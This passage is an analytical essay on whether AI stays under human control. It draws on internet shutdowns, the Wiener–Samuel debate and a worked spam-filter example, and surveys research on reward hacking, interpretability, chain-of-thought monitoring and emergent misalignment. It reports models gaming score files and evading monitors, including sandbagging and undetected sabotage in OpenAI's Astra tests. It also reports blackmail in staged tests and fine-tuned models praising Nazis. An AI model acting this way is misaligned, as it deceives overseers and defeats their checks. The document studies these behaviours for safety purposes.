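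Governments have since shown that they can disconnect most of a country. During the protests of January 2011, the Egyptian authorities ordered internet providers to cut their connections, and nearly all of the country was offline for about five days. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development put the direct cost at about $90 million or more. This estimate covered only lost revenue from telephone and internet services, not losses in businesses such as tourism, online trade and call centres. President Mubarak resigned on 11 February despite the shutdown.

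Iran's government cut most of its people off from the global internet for about a week in November 2019, during protests over petrol prices. It had prepared by building a national network, which kept many domestic services running. Amnesty International later argued that the shutdown had helped hide the killing of protesters. The government controlled access to the internet that week, and most Iranians had less control over it than before.

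These cases show that controlling one computer is different from controlling a network. The owner of a computer can unplug it with little harm to anyone else, but this does not stop a worm on other people's computers. A government can disconnect a whole country from the internet, but that cuts off hospitals and shops along with whatever it wanted to stop. Shutting down a network therefore does more harm as people come to depend on it, even though the off switch works as well as ever.

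### The internet already included machine learning

People have lived with systems trained on data for years online, although this comparison has so far treated computers and the internet as conventional software and AI as something new. Search engines use such systems to help decide which pages to show first, and security programs such as Falcon use them to recognise attacks. Social media companies use them to choose what appears in each person's feed. Typically, developers train a system on records of what people clicked on, liked or replied to, then show each user the posts it rates most likely to get a similar response.

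Twitter's feed provides unusually good evidence of the effects this can have. When the company introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group of users, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on the old chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, several of whom worked at Twitter, later used this group to measure how much the ranking increased the reach of posts by elected politicians. In six of the seven countries they studied, the ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. They did not find that it favoured the far left or far right over moderates, although many people believed it did.

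Because Twitter had assigned the accounts at random, the ranked feed very likely caused the difference, not who happened to use it. The study did not establish why the difference arose or show that the feed changed anyone's vote. Right-wing politicians might have written posts that got more reactions. But Twitter had trained the system to find posts that users would respond to, not to produce the political tilt that appeared in six countries.

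Twitter had strong control over the feed in one sense, since it could turn the ranking off and had done so for a large group of people. But its staff needed an experiment to find out what the ranking did to political posts, and only the company could run it. Outsiders were far less likely to notice the problem, let alone correct it. Anyone who says that people will live with AI as they have lived with the internet is therefore partly predicting more cases like this one.

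The history of computers and the internet gives more reason to expect that people can intervene and recover from failures than that they can predict them, but the conditions for recovery were fairly favourable. The 1988 Morris worm did not change its methods while programmers at Berkeley and MIT captured copies and turned them back into readable code, which took until the morning of 4 November. CrowdStrike's engineers could trace millions of crashes to one missing value. Nearly everything that failed could be restored, although thousands of organisations spent hours or days repairing their computers, and patients whose operations had been cancelled had to wait.

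## Does AI stay under control because people made it?

Morris wrote his worm himself, and CrowdStrike's own staff produced the faulty file, yet both lost control of what they had made, at least for a time. Many people still expect AI to remain under control because people make it. Their argument is older than the internet, and it has four steps:

1. People build AI systems.
2. An AI system has no will of its own.
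3. So whatever the system does comes from people.
4. So people control what it does.

The argument is attractive because it seems to rule out the usual way people lose control of others, such as an employee with private plans or a dog that disobeys. If a machine has only the purposes people gave it, nothing in it could turn against them. Anything that goes wrong must then be a human mistake, which humans can fix.

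### The argument from Lovelace to the present

The mathematician Ada Lovelace gave an early version of this idea in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote in Note G, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. She was warning readers not to exaggerate the machine's powers, and she did not discuss there whether it was safe. She also did not think giving it orders would be simple. In Note D, reprinted by Classics in the History of Psychology, she observed that several sets of operations would often run at once and affect one another, and that even tracing them all correctly would be difficult.

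In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) extended the argument to machines that learn. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she says a robot can be a servant without being a person. She counts a digital assistant that listens and talks as a robot, so her argument also covers chatbots. In her view, people determine a robot's goals and behaviour either directly, by specifying its intelligence, or more indirectly, by specifying how it acquires its intelligence. Either way, she argues, robots exist only because people decided to create them.

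In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen described AI as mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control, and said it was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He listed control as if it were the same sort of fact as building and owning, which can be checked in records. But checking who controls a machine requires watching what happens when someone tries to change what it is doing.

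The argument is also common in newspapers. *The dangers of AI*, a JNS comment piece from autumn 2026, describes AI as a tool that cannot "plot" to kill humans, though people must handle it safely. In *Praise tools!*, Vanamölder and Vanamölder compare AI with a cordless circular saw and a word processor, and ask users to learn to use it well and take responsibility for the results. Users can control the saw because its maker designed it to run when they pull the trigger and stop when they let go. A saw without a working trigger would also be made by people, but its user couldn't control it this way.

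### What does it mean for behaviour to come from people?

Step 1 is true, and Bryson is right that it remains true when people build a machine indirectly. The statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design even better machines. If people built the first one, the later ones would exist because of a human decision. But this would be true whether or not anyone could control them, so it is not evidence that anyone could.

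Step 3 is harder to assess because "comes from people" can mean that people caused what the machine does, that they intended it, or that they knew it would happen. Only the first follows from people having built the machine. When a badly designed house falls down, the architect helped cause the collapse without intending or expecting it.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, discussed Lovelace's remark in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. To the claim that a machine can never take people by surprise, he replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out carefully what they would do. He thought his opponents were assuming that a mind that knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. This is false of people, who can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still be unable to tell who will win from most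 positions.

Turing expected critics to reply that the surprise happens in the observer's mind and is no credit to the machine. They may be right, but this matters only if the question is whether machines are creative. For someone relying on a machine, it makes no difference whether an unexpected result comes from the machine's originality or a gap in their own calculations, because they didn't foresee it either way.

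According to a modern defence of Lovelace in The American Scholar, a computer cannot think but "preserves our thoughts in executable form". This is a fair description of much conventional software, including the Morris worm, which preserved the one-in-seven rule exactly as Morris wrote it, including his mistake.

### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years after Turing's paper, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel disagreed in the journal Science about whether a machine could escape its makers' control. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Samuel worked at IBM, where he had written a program that learned to play draughts.

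In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He also rejected the conclusion people often drew from this belief, that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who could interfere with it or change its purpose at any time.

Draughts was one of Wiener's main examples. A simple game-playing program gives numerical weights to factors such as how many pieces each side has and how freely they can move, then plays the move with the highest total. A program that learns also stops from time to time to work out which weights fit the games it won better than those it lost. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them. He concluded that their makers no longer had fully effective control of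 them, because both their moves and their weights could be unexpected.

Wiener also argued that, although people might eventually understand any machine they could build, they might do so long after the machine had finished its work. He compared this with ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but do not tell him what position he is in, so he cannot stand up. Someone with an off switch may likewise learn too late that they need to use it. For example, the owner of a bottle factory might program it for maximum productivity and go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

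A mistake about the goal could be far more serious in war. Wiener thought militaries would use learning machines to decide when to fire nuclear missiles. They could not train the machines on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. Wiener urged people to be quite sure they had given a machine the purpose they really wanted, especially if it would act too quickly for them to step in.

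Wiener also compared machines with slaves. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought that nobody could be completely both, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman owners. In a later book, quoted in *Robot Makes Free* (Nemenyi, 2023), he warned that the future would not be a "comfortable hammock" in which robot slaves waited on people. The comparison with slaves is the weakest part of his case, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would come to have any.

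Samuel replied in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints a long extract. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer wrote. Anyone who disagrees, he said, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

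Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in draft comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern about automation almost paranoid and said events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. He complained that people who followed Wiener were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* also supports Samuel on this point, noting that Wiener's predictions did not come true.

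Samuel was right that his program contained nothing mysterious. He had chosen the game, the goal and the method by which the program changed its weights. He could turn the computer off, and a delay would only have lost him a game of draughts. He was also right that computers did a great deal of good in the following decades. But those decades barely tested Wiener's central worry, because few people in 1981 depended on systems that learned.

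Wiener was right that Samuel had not foreseen his program's best moves. Samuel intended it to win and to adjust its weights, but he did not choose the weights it ended up with. He could still call the resulting moves his "subsidiary" intentions, but the word would then cover moves he had never thought of, and knowing his intentions would not have helped anyone predict them. Samuel did at least choose the list of game features that his program considered, whereas the developers of a language model do not write a comparable list.

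Wiener may have made too much of a program beating its programmer, since a good programmer can be a poor draughts player. People at the time also exaggerated the program's ability. After it won a game in 1962, its opponent wrote that no human had given him such competition in an endgame since 1954. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes this praise and includes a comment from a later draughts programmer, who disagrees with most of it. But even a mediocre program can make a move its programmer did not expect, and Wiener's argument depends only on that.

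The two men also partly missed each other's point. Samuel insisted that a machine is not a genie, but Wiener had used genies and other magic from old stories as examples of things that do exactly what people ask. The danger in those stories comes from a badly chosen wish. Even if Samuel was right that everything in the machine comes from people, Wiener was right that people might put in the wrong thing.

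A mistake by Google shows how both can be right about a current system. JNS recounts that in 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini image generator for pictures of Vikings, America's founders or Nazi soldiers, it showed Black, Asian or Native American people. Google had built the system with diversity in mind, so the behaviour came from people, as Samuel would have said. But Google did not want pictures of Black Nazis. The errors were so obvious that users noticed them at once, so Google could withdraw the system quickly. JNS warns that users may not notice less obvious mistakes.

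### Does it matter that a machine has no will?

Samuel's claim that machines have no will is hard to test because people disagree about what a will is. The philosophical paper *Can Machines Think?* quotes a dictionary definition that contrasts a machine with a being that has "life, consciousness and will". If "machine" is defined this way, no machine has a will, including one that nobody can stop. Samuel's claim would then be true, but it would give no information about whether people control machines.

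If it is true in a stronger sense, and no AI system will ever want anything, then no machine will hate people or resent working for them. That would be some comfort, but things without wills often do harm, as the Morris worm did. JNS gives the examples of a meteor, a virus from a laboratory and harmful code spreading through the internet, although it also uses AI's inability to "plot" as a reason not to make AI itself the main target of safety work.

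Financial markets can go wrong in the same way. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. US regulators later traced much of the fall to one firm's program for selling contracts on the future value of shares. The program was designed to sell faster when recent trading was heavier, so it sped up when other firms' programs began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves. An automatic five-second pause on the exchange helped halt the fall. None of the programs had a will, and the people who wrote them were not trying to cause a crash.

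Wiener and Samuel agreed about this more than their exchange suggests. Samuel's comments of 1981 quote an earlier paper in which Wiener said that the danger of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any independent will, a conclusion Samuel thought was still correct. If it is, Samuel's point about the will answers only part of Wiener's later article, because a bottle factory can bankrupt its owner, and a war machine can follow the rules of the wrong game, without having a will.

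A program can also work against someone without having a will. If a person playing Samuel's program set a trap, the program might well avoid it, and the person could lose even if they were certain that the program had no wish to win.

### From making a machine to controlling it

People can accept that a machine's behaviour comes from its makers and still deny that the makers control it. To get from step 3 to step 4, people who argue from authorship would have to show that the makers chose the right instructions, could tell when something was going wrong, and could stop it in time. All three may be true of a particular system, but people who rely on this argument assume them without evidence.

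Making something does give people advantages in controlling it. Nobody designed the smallpox virus, so doctors had to study it as they found it. The makers of an AI system can decide how to build it, test it before release, keep a way to shut it down, or not release it at all. This is a good reason to think AI is easier to control than a virus or a meteor. But makers have to use these advantages, which CrowdStrike failed to do with its faulty file, and they can lose some of them by releasing the system.

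The astronaut John Glenn could control his spacecraft even though he had not made it. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, recounts that when the automatic controls began to malfunction, Glenn insisted on flying it by hand. He could take over because he knew that something was wrong and the spacecraft had manual controls. Without them, even its designers on the ground could not have flown it by hand.

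Hong also quotes the microbiologist René Dubos, who said that technology cannot escape human control in theory, but in practice follows a largely independent course. Dubos was talking about technology as a whole, so his remark applies mainly to collective control. People can lack that control even when every machine has an off switch, as happened with leaded petrol.

Some people who expected machines to become very capable treated controlling them as a separate task from building them. Good (1966) wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. His condition implies that people could build such a machine without it being docile.

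The magazine feature *Machines Smarter Than Men?* quotes a scientist named Fano, who compared the computer with a knife. An irresponsible person can use a knife as a weapon, but nobody would ban knives for that reason. This comparison puts the blame for harm on the user. Fano also compared trying to hold the technology back with trying to stop a river from reaching the sea, and he thought people should build dams to control the flow. That comparison implies that control depends on work people still have to do.

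### Responsibility and control

Bryson's best defence of the tool view is that legal and moral responsibility for a robot should work as it does for any other tool. If a tool causes damage, the fault ordinarily lies with its operator, or with its manufacturer if it was badly made. This argument doesn't require makers to know what their machines will do. Bryson objects to talk of machines making ethical decisions because it lets people avoid responsibility for how they build and use those machines. She sees no more reason to treat an autonomous gun as a moral agent than to treat a dishwasher as one.

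This defence avoids most of Wiener's objections. Even if a learning machine does something its makers neither intended nor foresaw, they still decided to build it and someone decided to use it. It would be unfair for them to take the profits when it works and blame the machine when it fails. Bryson also worries about what companies would do if the public accepted that excuse. When a train misses its stop at an unstaffed station, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved money on staff and become less answerable to its passengers.

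But this argument is about who is responsible for harm, and it can be correct even when nobody was able to prevent the harm. The railway may be entirely responsible for the missed stop, but the passenger has still missed the flight. Bryson also compares blaming robots with blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib prison, and says that ultimate responsibility lies with the chain of command that created their working environment. People often hold commanders responsible for soldiers they failed to control. Morris was responsible for his worm in the same way, and a court convicted him even though he had been unable to stop it.

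Bryson distinguishes an accurate description of robots from an appropriate way to think about and sell them. Her claim that people own robots and determine their goals is meant as an accurate description, while her claim that people should keep responsibility for them is about what is appropriate. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, a paper on whether AI should have moral standing, she says that the place of AI in society requires "normative, not descriptive reasoning", or reasoning about what people ought to do. This is a sound way to assign responsibility, but whether anyone can stop a particular system is a descriptive question.

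Responsibility can still lead to better control. A company that expects to pay for the harm its product does has a reason to test it, monitor it and keep a way to withdraw it. This depends on whether courts and governments make the company pay and whether it knows how to make the product safe. The improvements may also come too late for people already harmed. CrowdStrike, for example, adopted staged releases for its data files only after the crash.

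## How does a learned system differ from a program that someone wrote?

The makers of a system can more easily control it if they understand how it works. But the makers of a learned system may not know what rule it follows, as with the program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos. A spam filter small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens.

### A spam filter with two weights

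To filter spam, a programmer might write a rule that sends every message containing the word "free" to the spam folder. Anyone who can read the program can find that rule, see that it will also catch a note from a friend who is free on Tuesday, and delete the rule. Messages without the word "free" will go where they went before.

A learned filter has no such line. Suppose it checks for two words, "free" and "invoice", and has one weight for each, both starting at 0. To score a message, it adds up the weights of the words it finds and applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), to the total, s. The resulting score, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the message is spam. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, which means the filter rates the message as equally likely to be spam or not.

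After each training message, the training program subtracts the score from the right answer, which is 1 for spam and 0 for a legitimate message. It adds the difference to the weight of each word in that message. A setting called the learning rate controls how much of the difference the program adds. Here the rate is 1, so the program adds the full difference.

The first training message is spam and contains both "free" and "invoice". Its score is 0.5 and the right answer is 1, so both weights rise to 0.5. The second is a legitimate message from a supplier and contains "invoice" but not "free". It scores 0.62 when it should score 0, so the weight for "invoice" falls to about −0.12 and the weight for "free" stays at 0.5. A new message with both words now has a total of 0.38 and scores about 0.59. If the filter blocks everything above 0.5, it will block this message.

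The filter's decision about a message with both words comes from two numbers it learned from two messages, and no line in the filter states a rule for that case. Correcting the filter about the supplier also changed how it scores other messages. For example, a message with both words would have scored 0.73 before the correction. If the supplier sends another invoice and the training program corrects the filter again, the weight for "invoice" falls to −0.59 and a message with both words scores only 0.48. The filter will then let through the original spam message, although nobody has given it any new information about that message.

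### From two weights to a language model

In a system with two weights, a person can follow every step and correct the weights by hand if they come out wrong. Large language models have billions of weights, and a single weight usually doesn't stand for anything as simple as the word "free".

Developers begin with pretraining, for which they cut an enormous amount of text into tokens (words or parts of words). Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This works much like training the spam filter, except that the right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it. A model will continue a chemistry lesson or a villain's speech more accurately if its weights capture something about chemistry or villains, but nobody decides which of these things it learns.

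The result is good at continuing text but not at answering people. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes language models as pure predictors of the next token until further training turns them into an assistant. One method of further training is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, a program or another model.

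Developers write a lot of conventional software when they build a model, including the program that adjusts its weights. They could check every line of that software and still not know whether the finished model will give bad medical advice.

### Training towards a stand-in

Developers use training because they cannot write down the right answer to every request in advance. Training requires a score, but developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they score something measurable that usually occurs with it.

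For a spam filter, the aim might be to block messages people don't want, and the measure might be how often people press the "report spam" button. Some people press it on newsletters they signed up for, because this is quicker than unsubscribing. Training then raises the weights of words that are common in newsletters. The arithmetic is correct, but the filter learns to block messages that other subscribers want, because training adjusts the weights to fit the measure even where it differs from the aim.

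Reinforcement learning makes a model's behavior harder to foresee because the model can try things its developers never considered. Developers often score a model's code by running automatic tests. Code that solves the problem will pass, but so will code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers. Both get the same reward, so training makes both more likely. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for exploiting the tests instead of solving the problem.

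Cheating of this kind can also affect behaviour outside the task. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model trained to cheat on real coding problems (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The model scored 0% on their main test for malicious answers, but it deceived, invented facts and sabotaged oversight more often. They warn that as models surpass people at some tasks, graders may become unable to tell a cheat from a solution.

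Anthropic found a similar mismatch when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Staff asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it raised the score by editing the file that held it. This met the literal request, but one case does not show which part of training was responsible.

Companies can give a chatbot standing instructions in ordinary language, called a "system prompt", which they send along with each user's message. In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman describes a leaked system prompt for Claude with hundreds of rules, many of which seem to respond to things earlier versions did wrong. The model processes the system prompt as additional text, which makes some answers more likely than others. The computer does not carry out the rules line by line, as it would the instructions in a program.

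Zuckerman also discusses how, for about 24 hours in May 2025, the chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to most questions, whatever the subject. When the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked Grok why, it produced what was supposedly the instruction responsible. Zuckerman thinks an engineer may have applied an instruction too widely, but that Grok may also have made up a plausible explanation. If a conventional program had repeated the same message all day, its programmers could have read the code to find out why, but Tufekci had only Grok's answer.

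### What people can read inside a model

Developers can look up any weight in their own model, but they can't tell what the model will do from a list of billions of numbers. An essay in Communications of the ACM (2022) compared large models to "alien organisms" that researchers study from outside, and predicted that part of computer science would become a kind of natural science. Researchers can now see more of what happens inside these models than that comparison suggests.

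A recent example is Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A model processes text in stages called layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated how a small change in that list would affect the words the model produced then or later, and averaged the results over a thousand passages. This gave them a pattern of activity for each word in the model's vocabulary that makes the word more likely to appear. By checking which patterns are active at a given moment, they get a short list of words, which often do not appear in the model's output.

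Researchers tested whether the patterns inside Claude help produce its answers by changing those patterns. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered 8. The word "spider" is in neither the text nor the answer, but the pattern for it became active partway through. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6. This showed that the pattern helped produce the answer and did not just accompany it.

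The method could help people notice misbehaviour. While Claude Opus 4.6 was typing false figures into the score file, the pattern for "manipulation" was active. In another model, which researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, the patterns for "secretly" and "fraud" were active at the start of answers to ordinary coding requests, even where the code looked normal.

But a list of words is much less informative than a program's logic. The pattern for "fake" was active both in the sabotaging model and in a normal model reading a made-up scenario, so someone monitoring a model cannot tell from that word alone whether anything is wrong. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's activity. When Anthropic removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, though it could barely do multi-step reasoning. The basic method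 covers only words that are single tokens, and readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Anthropic was also studying its own models, although Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the results on another developer's model.

A simpler way to look inside a model is to read its "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It is in ordinary language, so people or other programs can check it for signs of trouble. This check is reliable only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

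This has become less certain with OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, over what appears in its written reasoning, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately perform badly without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI's longer safety document, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

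OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The evidence for evasion came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade, and the company found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary text. Both findings may well be right, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, a drop in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour when the reasoning reveals less. A conventional program does not become harder to read in this way when its programmers improve its behaviour.

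### Emergent misalignment

Developers mostly correct a model by training it further, so they need to know what else the training will change. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer whose code had a security flaw that the answer did not mention.

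The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But it also praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The new training data contained nothing of this kind. The researchers called the effect "emergent misalignment".

They also trained two control models. One learned from the same requests with secure code, and it did not become misaligned. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for the flaws for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. It did not become misaligned on the standard questions either, so insecure code alone cannot explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on the model learning to give people flawed code without telling them.

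The original experiment is usually cited as finding that about 20% of answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this figure comes from eight questions the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is fairer, and it means the model usually gave acceptable answers.

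In follow-up experiments, many other kinds of data produced the same effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of wrong advice in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice caused misalignment, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared when they rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers through reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of about 17% to 35% across several models and subjects after training on bad data, and very little misalignment after training on good data.

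Some models are more vulnerable than others. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 models with publicly available weights showed it both times the researchers trained them. These two were among the largest, and larger models were generally more affected. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on 13 sets of data and found no clear connection with size. The studies may disagree because they measured misalignment differently, and it is too early to say that larger models are more at risk.

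The form of the data also matters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. Seemingly minor properties of the training examples changed the result. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Misalignment fell by about half on average. This is good evidence against the idea that emergent misalignment is a general law of language models. It is less reassuring for developers, who would probably not expect format to matter so much.

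Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to imitate many kinds of characters, including bad ones, during pretraining. Strengthening an internal pattern associated with bad characters makes bad advice more likely, but also affects answers on other subjects. They found a pattern that was most active on quotations from morally dubious people. Adding it to normal GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned versions reduced them.

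Li and colleagues doubt that the model takes on an evil character as a whole. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 test questions, then measured how far the activity for each question was from the training average. After fine-tuning, the model gave worse answers to the closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 (−1 would mean that ranking the questions by distance exactly reversed their ranking by how bad the answers were). When they instead told a normal model to act evil, distance made no difference.

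If this holds up, developers could partly predict the side effects of fine-tuning before they start. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. But the correlation of −0.73 was calculated from averages for groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer where it was strongest, using scores from an AI judge that agreed only moderately with a human. A developer could use it to identify riskier questions, but not to predict what the model will answer.

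### Repairs that pass the tests

Developers have several ways to prevent or undo emergent misalignment, and most work fairly well on standard tests. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the narrow task before the wider misalignment appeared. By stopping training early, they avoided the misalignment and kept an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code, and afterward only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* found a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments, but it was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers had made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

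A test can cover everything the two-word spam filter might do, since the filter can only find one word, the other, both or neither. Nobody can test a language model on every possible message, so developers test a sample and assume that the model will behave similarly elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes containing something poisonous and the rest for ordinary dishes without fish. None of the model's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip".

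Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a larger effect. When a fifth of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. That rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for the answer in a format from the programming language Python. A developer who tested this model with only the standard questions would have approved it.

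The researchers also tried to repair a model already trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. Misalignment almost disappeared on the standard questions, but with the Python format it was still 0.41%, about ten times as high. That rate is low, and the repair mostly worked, but the developer would have to think of asking for Python to find the remaining misalignment.

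Betley's second control had the same problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a later model, GPT-4.1, on the insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate reason. The model still gave good answers to the standard questions, but when a question came with a similar note about preparing a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed hardly any of this effect.

Another fix is "inoculation prompting", in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the unwanted behaviour look like something the user requested. The aim is for the model to behave that way only when asked. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with 90 harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, a model trained on these answers gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as the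 training examples.

The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them rarely or never called themselves Hitler when the instruction was absent. But the models often did so again when the researchers told them *never* to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between models, and a different inoculation prompt worked better, so this example shows what can happen and is not typical. Still, programmers do not normally have to worry that a line forbidding something will cause it.

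A model may also respond differently to a test because it looks like a test. In one of Anthropic's staged scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone, but it sometimes did after researchers switched off its internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Looking inside a model can sometimes reveal what a test misses. Wang and colleagues found that an internal pattern they had linked to bad characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was harmful, while the model still scored 0% for misaligned answers.

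### Is the difference one of kind or degree?

People often sum up these differences by saying that AI is grown, not built. The phrase predates language models and first described ordinary software. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks wrote in his essay "No Silver Bullet", quoted in *Growing Software*, that programs had become too complicated to specify accurately in advance and too complex to build without faults. He thought programmers should learn from living things, which are "grown, not built". If this was already true of conventional software, learned systems may differ from it only in degree.

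I think the reply fails on specification. Brooks was right that programmers cannot foresee everything they will need, and CrowdStrike's faulty Falcon update shows that written instructions can conflict. But as *Growing Software* points out, Brooks meant that people should build a program in small, deliberate steps as they came to understand the problem better. Someone still wrote the instructions at every step, as someone did for Falcon. No one wrote an instruction for GPT-4o to praise Nazis, or a set of instructions that combined to produce that result. The developers chose examples and a measure, and training produced the behaviour, which makes the difference from a written program one of kind.

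The line between learned systems and programs that people wrote is becoming less clear, because AI now writes a lot of conventional code. *Growing Software* describes Enrichlead, a start-up whose founder boasted that AI had written all of its code. Within days, people found beginners' mistakes that let anyone use paid features or change data. The founder could not fix them with the same AI tool, and the project closed. A competent programmer could still have read the code and found the mistakes, which nobody can do with the weights of a language model.

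The reply is much stronger on prediction. In a 2003 lecture, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport worried that computing might come to resemble biology more than logic. According to Communications of the ACM, he was mostly talking about complex software that people had written. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but this takes a lot of work, and few programs in everyday use have such a proof. Developers test the rest on a sample of cases and hope that is enough.

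Engineers also rely on things they know only statistically. They know the strength of timber, for example, largely from breaking samples of it. This works because a beam in a roof carries much the same kind of load as the samples did. Users of a language model, however, send it requests that its testers never thought of, and changing a road trip to a fishing trip in a request can be enough to change the answer. A language model is therefore much harder to predict than nearly all the software people use, but the difference is one of degree. The difference is closer to one of kind for the few programs that have been proved correct, because nobody can yet offer a comparable guarantee for a large language model.

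Repairing a model also differs in degree from repairing conventional software. Software patches can cause new faults, which is one reason some administrators in 1988 were slow to install them. Developers can completely undo a bad change to a model by restoring an earlier copy of the weights, just as a company can reinstall an old version of a program, but they lose everything else the model has learned since.

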